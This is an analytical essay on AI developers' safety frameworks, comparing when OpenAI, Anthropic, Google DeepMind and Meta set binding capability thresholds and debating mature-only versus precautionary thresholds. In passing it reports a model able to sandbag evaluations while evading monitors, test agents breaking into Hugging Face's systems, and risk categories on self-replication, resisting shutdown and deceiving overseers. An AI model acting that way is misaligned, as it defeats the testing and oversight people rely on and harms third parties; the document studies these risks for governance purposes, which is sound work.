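# When an AI risk domain can support a binding threshold: threat models and measurement

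## What binding thresholds and monitored domains are

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first framework that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

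Nine of the twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a described level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with little training make a known biological weapon. By writing the level down early, the company decides how to respond before it has a finished model it would like to sell. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes a sequence in which a company fixes the thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each, and is prepared to pause if those mitigations are not in place.

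A binding threshold is one that obliges the developer to act when it is crossed, under its own policy or under law. In a monitored domain, the developer studies or tests the risk without such a threshold. Developers do not set binding thresholds for every danger. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has one for help with biological weapons but not for help with nuclear weapons, and the reason can hardly be that a nuclear weapon would do less damage. This raises the questions of why some domains lack binding thresholds and what evidence would be enough to give them one.

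### From a harm to a safeguard

A threshold has an effect only as part of a series of steps that connects a harm to a safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out every step for biological weapons.

The chain starts with a harm scenario, or threat model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where AI changes the outcome. The feared harm here is more frequent attacks by non-state groups using agents that experts already know about. The next link is the capability that would enable these attacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes a model that gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create such a threat. This help must be uplift, a change in what a person or group can achieve because they have access to the AI system. Uplift is measured against a baseline, the tools and help assumed to be available without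 the system. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

Next comes a test. OpenAI uses questions written by domain experts that cover every stage of making such a weapon, including troubleshooting laboratory work. The fourth link is a score that signals concern, which OpenAI sets beforehand and calls an "indicative threshold". The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful behaviour) or laboratory studies. The group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. If the decision is that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before releasing it, and security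 controls against theft while still developing it.

A binding threshold needs every link in this chain. Without a harm scenario, nobody can say whether a model's high score on biology questions matters, since a good tutor would also score well. Without a named capability, the testers know what harm they fear but not what to look for. Without a test, nobody can tell which models meet the threshold. Without a score fixed beforehand, a result of 61 percent can arrive a week before launch, and the people who want to launch can argue about what it means. If nobody is responsible for deciding, nobody may act on the results. Without a safeguard, the company can reach the right conclusion and still have no protection to put in place. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out adequate safeguards for its higher "Critical" thresholds, so it included a requirement to halt further development until they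 exist.

That stop was first tested in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by monitoring every use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluation. It also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of an earlier security incident. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later.

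The chain worked in the sense that a finding led to costly action. It is harder to say whether OpenAI did what its framework required. The framework requires a halt, but the company paused only parts of the work and continued with smaller runs under stricter controls. That may satisfy the wording, but OpenAI interpreted the wording itself.

### What a test score can establish

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help to cause a catastrophe, so developers rely on proxy evaluations, which measure something easier to test and indicate that a threshold may be near. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties, notes that some evaluations can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high result does not establish that it has. For example, a model that fails easy laboratory questions probably can't guide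 a novice through the hard ones, but a model that answers them all may still be of little use in practical laboratory work.

A test can rule out a capability only if it brings out the model's full ability. The effort to do this is called elicitation. OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, its best supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, since a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because someone may later find a better technique.

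A model may make its own capabilities hard to measure by sandbagging, which is performing worse on a test than under real conditions. This is more of a concern when the model has evaluation awareness, meaning it recognizes that it is probably being tested. Evaluation awareness is one form of situational awareness, a model's grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the released Astra reports that the model could underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result is evidence that it can do this but little evidence that it is inclined to. The ability alone is still a problem for a threshold that depends on a low score, because the score may understate what the model can do.

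Many of these abilities are also dual-use capabilities, which means they serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps people who need to repair the software and people who want to break into it, and a test of flaw-finding gives the same score for both uses.

Many results therefore show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. A framework needs a rule for these cases, or the most confident person in the meeting will decide. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, as in its August announcement about Astra.

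### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as "no more than one chance in 10,000 a year of contributing to an attack that kills over 50 people". People often use the terms loosely. The UK government's document, for example, uses "risk thresholds" throughout its outline of capability scaling. But converting one kind of threshold into the other takes considerable work.

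A toy calculation with invented figures shows how much. Let N be the number of people who attempt such an attack in a year, p₀ the chance that each succeeds with baseline tools, and p₁ the chance with the model's help. The risk that the model adds is then roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀).

With ten attempts a year, a baseline chance of one in a million and an assisted chance of one in 50,000, the added risk is 10 × (0.00002 − 0.000001) = 0.00019, or about two in 10,000, which is over the limit. With four attempts a year, the added risk would be under it. Testing the model helps estimate the assisted chance, p₁, and comparison with people who lack the model helps estimate the baseline chance, p₀. Neither helps estimate the number of attempts, N, which depends on how many people want to make one and on what stops them.

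Developers mostly publish capability thresholds, though they also publish severity lines. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its governance framework sets a much lower line, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These lines specify how bad an outcome must be for the framework to apply, but not how likely it is allowed to be. OpenAI says it estimates probabilities for several domains, but it gives no maximum. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has mixed capability and risk thresholds. METR quotes DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this capability threshold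 includes a risk estimate.

The baselines also differ. OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. The novel weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a world with the best models of 2023. A model could therefore meet one of these thresholds but not another, even if all three developers agreed on what it can do.

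### Three senses of "binding"

In the first sense, a threshold binds because the company has promised to abide by it. OpenAI pledges not to deploy models above its High thresholds until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If it broke the pledge, its board, its staff and the press could object, but the promise alone gives outsiders no remedy beyond objecting.

In a second, weaker sense, the threshold rests on a promise that the company may revise. This is the usual case, since all twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for updates. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the competitor. A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026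 and now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. By July it had revised the new text four times, and three of those revisions changed how it defines or applies a threshold. The revisions may have been made in good faith, since Anthropic admits that one of the thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, has been hard to define. But a promise that a company can reword within weeks is weaker than a fixed one, even when both appear in the same table of commitments.

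The third sense is a legal duty, though neither of the two main laws sets a level of dangerous capability.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework. According to the clause METR quotes, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer chooses where to set these thresholds, which may have several tiers. SB 53 therefore makes a company's own commitments closer to a duty, but the company still decides how much to commit to.

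The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Providers can show that they meet those duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. For each systemic risk they identify, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates or a model's propensities. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached, so that a developer doesn't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The measurability requirement is the difficult one, because poor measurement is a common reason for having no threshold.

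OpenAI's governance framework is its official response to both. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, so the company now has one document for complying with the law and another that goes further in places. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Where three developers stood in late 2026

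The table uses four marks. "Binding" means crossing a threshold triggers some duty, however modest, under the developer's published framework. "Exploratory" means the developer has called its levels or approach provisional. "Monitored" means study or testing without a threshold, and "absent" means the framework includes neither a threshold nor a programme of study for the domain. For Anthropic, the table covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy, though the company has other policies for other harms. The last column follows METR's account of version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April.

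| Domain | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Monitored | Absent | Binding, under one threshold for all CBRN weapons |
| Cyber offence | Binding | Absent | Binding |
| AI research automation | Binding | Binding, in part through outside review | Binding |
| Autonomy or loss of control | Exploratory | Binding, as a duty to report | Exploratory |
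| Manipulation | Exploratory, with no published tiers | Absent | Binding |

Anthropic is marked for loss of control because it has a threshold for AI systems with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work. At that threshold, the company commits to publishing its assessment of the models, its monitoring and the overall risk. This is an obligation, but a much lighter one than withholding a release. Anthropic's threshold for automated research triggers a set of internal security and monitoring plans, and it triggers outside review of the company's risk report only if the public version leaves out important information.

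Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its "Critical Capability Levels". Loss of control is marked because Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier version of its levels for deceptive reasoning as exploratory. The April update added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains, which partly fill the gap between monitoring a risk and setting a binding threshold for it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but is still below the critical level.

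OpenAI's column may be the next to change. The company promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, but in September it was still applying the April 2025 Critical cyber threshold to Astra. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and mentioned that a new framework was in preparation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, is organized by the stages of a model's life, from contained research to internal use to release, while the older frameworks are organized by domain.

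All three developers have binding thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. They differ on other domains, and the differences don't follow how severe the risks are. OpenAI left nuclear weapons as a research topic because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting, while Google DeepMind put them under the same threshold as biological weapons. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for manipulation, but OpenAI thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand. The oddest difference is over cyber offence. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy without a cyber threshold in the same summer that OpenAI held back parts of a model's development over one. The two companies were building similar models and could read the same research on hacking, so the evidence available to them cannot fully explain the difference.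 They must also disagree about what a threshold is for and how much a developer needs to know before setting one.

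## The case for binding only mature, measurable domains

One view is that a developer should promise to act on a threshold in a risk domain only after it has worked out how the harm would come about and found a test that tracks it. Until then, it studies the domain. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out this position most fully, and rests on the belief that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm.

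### Five criteria

OpenAI gives a domain binding thresholds only if the risk meets all five of these criteria.

| Criterion | What must be true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm | Fears with no account of how the harm would happen |
| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm | Dangers that no available test can track |
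| Severe | The threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Serious but smaller harms |
| Net new | Existing tools, such as those of 2021, do not allow the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost | Harms that the same people could already cause just as easily |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it | Slow harms that society has time to correct |

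A harm can be "plausible" without a precedent, and OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. To be "measurable", a risk needs a test whose score rises and falls with the danger. Testers can score almost any ability, but they could rank models by how moving their speeches are and still not know which model could cause a severe harm.

Whether a harm is "net new" depends on who causes it and at what cost. States have built biological weapons without AI, so the weapons are not new, but a novice building one would be. Because the last criterion contains an "or", a slow harm can qualify if nothing could stop or undo it.

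Greater severity does not make up for weak measurement. A danger that might kill several thousand people can get a threshold if there is a good test for it, while one that might kill millions gets none if nobody can test for it.

Four of the criteria come almost word for word from Meta, which OpenAI credits in a footnote. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), published two months earlier, considered only risks that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It had no separate criterion for measurability, but a risk counted as plausible only if Meta could define a threat scenario that testers could simulate. OpenAI made measurability a separate and stricter requirement, since testers can run a simulation without knowing how well it predicts real harm. Meta itself acknowledged that the science of evaluation could not yet supply definitive numbers for uplift, so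 senior managers approved the final judgement.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasons similarly in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It says only some risks warrant the special measures in safety frameworks, and its reasons are large-scale harm, a credible pathway and instantaneous or irreversible effects.

### Tracked and Research Categories

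OpenAI calls the qualifying domains Tracked Categories. The three are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, describes them as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". For each one, OpenAI promises to maintain a threat model, which its Safety Advisory Group must approve, and to measure the capability in every deployment that the framework covers. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and at the Critical level if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

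A Research Category is a capability that could cause or contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria. OpenAI promises to develop the threat models further, to work on better tests, and to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". It listed five such categories in 2025:

- long-range autonomy, meaning that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
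- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that a model can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources
- sandbagging
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code
- nuclear and radiological capability

OpenAI lists some of these for a reason other than immaturity. They do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against tracked risks. For example, a model that deceives its overseers may hurt nobody directly, but it makes the protection against biological misuse less reliable.

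A Research Category can become a Tracked one. OpenAI periodically reviews new research on each category and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether the evidence justifies changing the company's practices or the framework. The group then sends its recommendation to the company's leadership. OpenAI does not set a date by which a category must mature or describe how good a test must be to count as closely tracking a harm.

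### What moved in April 2025

OpenAI split the previous framework's Model Autonomy category into three. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities was a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk. It left long-range autonomy and autonomous replication out of the Tracked Categories because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature", but said both could qualify later.

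The case for self-improvement is weaker on measurement. OpenAI says it has separate evaluations for this capability but does not argue that they track the harm closely. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. OpenAI can study its own researchers, which helps, but it would still have to estimate how much they would have done without the model. It also describes the harm that follows from faster research as hard to predict. OpenAI seems to have applied the measurability criterion less strictly here than to autonomy, perhaps because it thought the danger too important to leave without a threshold, which would be a sensible reason but is not one of the five criteria.

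OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capability down to a Research Category. It argued that building a working nuclear weapon requires extensive, classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment. The physical barriers affect how plausible the harm is, and the secrecy limits who outside government can measure a model's contribution to it, if anyone can. OpenAI said it would keep training its models to refuse high-risk requests and would consult US national security officials.

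OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said that these risks did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It kept other measures, such as investigating influence operations and banning the use of its products for political manipulation. European rules later led OpenAI to include manipulation in its legal compliance document, but only as an exploratory area.

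### Why a premature threshold can do harm

The best argument for the criteria is about what happens when a threshold depends on a poor test. OpenAI wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm.

Suppose a developer tests 100 models, two of which are dangerous (all figures here are invented). A good test might catch 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it would produce about seven alarms, of which about two would be real. A test only loosely connected to the harm might catch 60 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 40 percent of the harmless ones. It would produce about 40 alarms on average, of which only about one would be real. It would also miss nearly one of the two dangerous models on average,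 and any model it missed would be released with a clean result.

Most alarms are false even with the good test, because dangerous models are rare in this example. If there are seven alarms, the developer can investigate each one with slower and better methods. If there are 40, the developer either delays dozens of harmless models or starts to ignore the results. Staff who have seen 39 false alarms are unlikely to stop a launch for the fortieth, and they may come to distrust the well-founded thresholds too.

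Without a causal pathway, even a very accurate score is of little use, because the developer does not know which safeguard would help. Meta argued in 2025 that starting from catastrophic outcomes let it concentrate on the most urgent ones instead of spreading its effort over "a wide range of theoretical risks". It also wanted to avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because it had a particular ability. Its scenarios covered an essential part of the route to a catastrophe. Meta reasoned that if a model could not enable that part, it could not be used to cause the outcome, whatever else it could do.

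OpenAI's handling of Astra, the model it placed at the Critical level for hacking in September 2026, gives this view some support. The threshold described specific abilities, so OpenAI could compare its findings with the wording. When Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark, OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning the model might have seen the material in training. It built a new test from 20 more recent software flaws and added expert-led assessments. In a mature field, testers have other ways to measure an ability when one test becomes doubtful. According to Fortune (2026), the result also led OpenAI to pause parts of its AI development over safety concerns, the first time it had done so.

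The argument is strongest where the safeguard is burdensome. A false alarm that stops a release does far more harm than one that leads to closer monitoring, so a test too crude to justify stopping a release may be good enough to trigger monitoring. The five criteria do not distinguish between these two uses.

### The risk that never qualifies

A severe risk that is hard to measure can remain a research topic indefinitely. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Mowshowitz accepts the nuclear change but disputes that threat models for autonomy are immature, and most sharply criticizes the removal of persuasion. Mowshowitz agrees that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society but says this does not let OpenAI "off the hook". That limited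 point seems right, because a company can support new laws on AI-generated content and also test how persuasive its next model is.

There is also an incentive problem, because the company that would have to pay for the safeguards decides how much to spend on the test that would trigger them. The test can be late even if the company acts in good faith, because more pressing projects keep coming up. For nuclear weapons, extra spending would not be enough, since OpenAI cannot obtain the classified information on its own.

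Models improve quickly. OpenAI's first launch under the new framework was in April 2025, when it found that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the High level in any Tracked Category. By February 2026 it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity, and by September it had one at the Critical level. A research programme without a deadline could easily take longer than the 17 months between April 2025 and September 2026.

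In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had used an attack without human direction as its example when defining long-range autonomy, the category it considered too immature for a threshold. The damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm, so the incident does not prove that the category should have had a threshold. But it suggests that a threat model can describe a real event before a company considers it mature enough to support a binding threshold.

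OpenAI's text partly answers the objection. Once a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, two of the Research Categories carry requirements:

- For long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a safeguards report on misalignment, which sets out why the model would not cause the harm on its own initiative.
- For undermining safeguards, the company's case that its protections work must hold up against any such ability or tendency that it has discovered.

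A monitored domain can affect a release without having its own threshold. OpenAI now has models at High and Critical, so this provision matters in practice.

However, it has three gaps. The first concerns autonomous replication, which OpenAI defines as causing severe harm without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories. A model could therefore be dangerous in this way but score below High everywhere else, and nothing would trigger the extra report. The only response OpenAI lists for replication is to convert it into a Tracked Category.

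One way to satisfy the misalignment report is to argue that the model cannot act autonomously, and OpenAI cites its long-range autonomy evaluations as an example of supporting evidence. It is odd to consider a domain too immature for a threshold and then use its tests as reassurance. If anything, reassurance needs a better test than a threshold does, because a falsely low score would help a dangerous model pass. OpenAI also lists other arguments, such as effective oversight, and a careful company would not rely on this one alone.

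The third gap is in when the safeguards apply. At the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", which does not obviously include a test run in a research cluster. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective tests, the safeguards it used for released products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI had suitable safeguards but did not apply them where the agents were running. It has since extended its monitoring. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still in progress in August 2026, when models were already approaching or reaching that level.

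Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its earlier policy in 2026, adds a difficult domain without giving up the criteria. The domain is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Meta looks for the failure of two safeguards that many routes to catastrophe would have to get past: the ability to assess a system before deployment and the ability to monitor it in operation. These are easier to test than the catastrophes that might follow, which Meta does not try to list. Less mature threat models remain under research, much as at OpenAI.

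Meta's treatment of loss of control weakens the claim that hard-to-measure risks can never qualify for a binding threshold, but Meta had to relax its standards to include it. Meta assumes that loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm and does not trace each step. A strict reading of "plausible" would require those steps. OpenAI could have made a similar assumption about autonomy in 2025, so its decision to hold that category back was partly a choice about how much of the pathway to harm to require.

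### Who judges the measurement

OpenAI also decides whether its own tests are good enough. It chooses the threat models, the evaluations and the scores that signal concern, and then makes a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

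Outsiders have a limited role. OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model if it decides that the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may choose to ask independent experts for an opinion. The company publishes its test results and reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it considers them necessary, and employees can report suspected violations. These measures make a bad decision harder to hide, but they do not give anyone outside the company the power to declare a domain mature or a test invalid.

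The same problem affects the safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and finds it unclear how much assurance would be enough. With Astra, OpenAI judged that the model was at the Critical level and that its protections were sufficient for release. The first judgement went against OpenAI's commercial interest, which is a reason to take it seriously, but the second served that interest, and the framework did not require an outsider to confirm it.

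Self-assessment also depends on having people to do the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (recounted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework makes the company's leadership responsible for resourcing the work but sets no minimum, so OpenAI could cut the staff who test its models without breaking any commitment in the text.

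## The case for setting thresholds before the evidence is complete

A developer that waits for a mature test also gets to decide when the test is mature, and it may never decide that it is. The opposing view is that a company should set a provisional threshold once it has good reason to fear a severe harm, and revise it as evidence arrives. On this view, the threshold should be lower when the science is less mature, to leave a wider safety margin, and a company that sets no threshold is in effect tolerating any level of risk.

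### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The idea comes from industries that have worked with uncertain dangers for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed that AI companies adopt the kind of limits on likelihood and severity that regulators set in other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

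A company can choose such a limit before it tests any model or knows how to measure the harm, because the choice is a judgement about how much harm society should tolerate. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to see a result and then declare it acceptable. They also think that the difficulty of choosing is a reason to start early, since companies already make the choice implicitly whenever they release a model. Older industries have not agreed on a limit either, and their limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion.

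Koessler and colleagues' proposal is fairly cautious. A company would define a risk threshold, work out which model capabilities would push the risk past it, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. Risk thresholds would inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests.

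A company that knows the limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk, and uncertainty makes that easy to do. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack, so that no single person controls the total.

### How the published frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI tested how far companies had taken up this approach. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks,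 analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

"Risk tolerance", the most risk a company is willing to accept, makes up 35 percent of the analysis group and so just under 9 percent of the total. Four-fifths of the tolerance score depends equally on whether the company describes its limit in words, attaches probabilities, and gives a full figure combining probability and severity. The remaining fifth covers how the company arrived at the limit, including whether it consulted the public or regulators. Meta had the highest tolerance score of the twelve companies at 22 percent, with 75, 10 and 0 percent on the three main criteria and 0 percent on the process.

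| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 7% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 4% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| Best score on every criterion, combined | 54% | 39% | 23% |

These figures rate documents, so a company with careful staff and a vague framework would score badly, and one that described a poor process in detail could score well. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to G42, an Emirati technology company. Anthropic's score is for a version it replaced in February 2026. Rankings also depend heavily on the criteria. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

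None of the twelve companies earned any credit for a full numerical tolerance, and that result doesn't depend much on the weights. Two companies cited immaturity as a reason for leaving something out. Google DeepMind attached no explicit acceptance criteria to its misalignment levels because it considered those levels exploratory. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, left out autonomy and nuclear risks because it found studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

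The companies could close part of the gap now. One that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. But in risk analysis the best practice reaches only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed to do better may not exist yet. This supports the case for waiting, but it applies more to estimating a risk than to stating how much of it a company would accept.

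### Safety margins and the burden of proof

A safety margin is the distance between the point where safeguards begin and the point where the developer thinks the danger begins. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires one. The margin should allow for a model that improves after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Companies' frameworks often omit it.

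Ziosi and colleagues classify the question of how to keep capability tests valid as one that lacks scientific consensus, but the inconsistent use of acceptance criteria as a shortcoming in implementation. If they are right, companies could improve their thresholds in some ways without waiting for researchers to agree about the tests. Ziosi and colleagues do not propose solutions, so they are not themselves advocating early thresholds.

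Koessler and colleagues think the margin should widen with the size and irreversibility of the harm. The Dutch nuclear industry applies a strict version of this principle. Its limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million a year for one that kills 100, so the limit becomes 100 times as strict when the death toll is ten times as high. OpenAI's five criteria do not widen the margin for more severe harms.

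A company can also build in a margin by treating a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. An unclear result therefore led to stronger safeguards, whereas a rule requiring proof of danger would have allowed the model's release with the old ones.

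Most tests are better at ruling out an ability than at establishing it, so a rule that waits for proof of danger requires evidence that those tests cannot supply. A precautionary rule instead applies until tests rule the ability out. But it depends on low scores being accurate, which sandbagging could undermine. It also stops distinguishing between models once tests cannot rule out the ability for any of them, and this grey zone leads some people to give up on preset thresholds.

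### Two companies that acted without proof

Anthropic applied its rule on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. It had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

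Anthropic knew that Opus 4 had more knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons than its predecessors. It did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, and it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already begun putting ASL-3 safeguards in place because it expected that upcoming models might need them, even though its latest model at the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 but kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, at ASL-2.

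The new measures included a filter on the model's use and limits on outbound network traffic (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The traffic limits make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that for some models the filter's running cost came close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users' requests. Filters of this kind also block some legitimate questions, but Anthropic did not have to give up the release.

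OpenAI made a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI said in the system card, its safety report, that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the High level for biology, but it treated the model as High anyway. It added automated monitoring of conversations about biology and a process for banning users who sought dangerous help.

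In February 2026 OpenAI did the same for hacking, applying the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without definitive evidence that it could automate an attack from start to finish. OpenAI redirected some suspicious requests to a weaker model, and security professionals could verify their identity to get fuller access. It did not estimate the cost of either decision. The visible burdens were the monitoring and the inconvenience to legitimate users, and both products went on sale. The partial pause over Astra in August 2026 was a greater burden.

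Nobody can say whether these were false alarms, partly because trials have not settled how much the models help novices. The cases show that acting on doubt can be manageable when the safeguards are nearly ready. They are weaker evidence for setting thresholds in immature domains, because both companies already had a threshold, a threat model and a plan for protection, and lacked only certainty about one model. In a domain such as autonomy, a company may not know which ability to look for or which safeguard would help. Anthropic later had to rework its early autonomy threshold.

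### What each kind of mistake costs

A simple calculation shows when doubt is enough. All the figures here are invented for illustration. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, H the cost of a missed danger, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If the company acts, it wastes C when the model turns out to be harmless, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C. If it does not act, the expected cost is p × H. Acting is the better choice when

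p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

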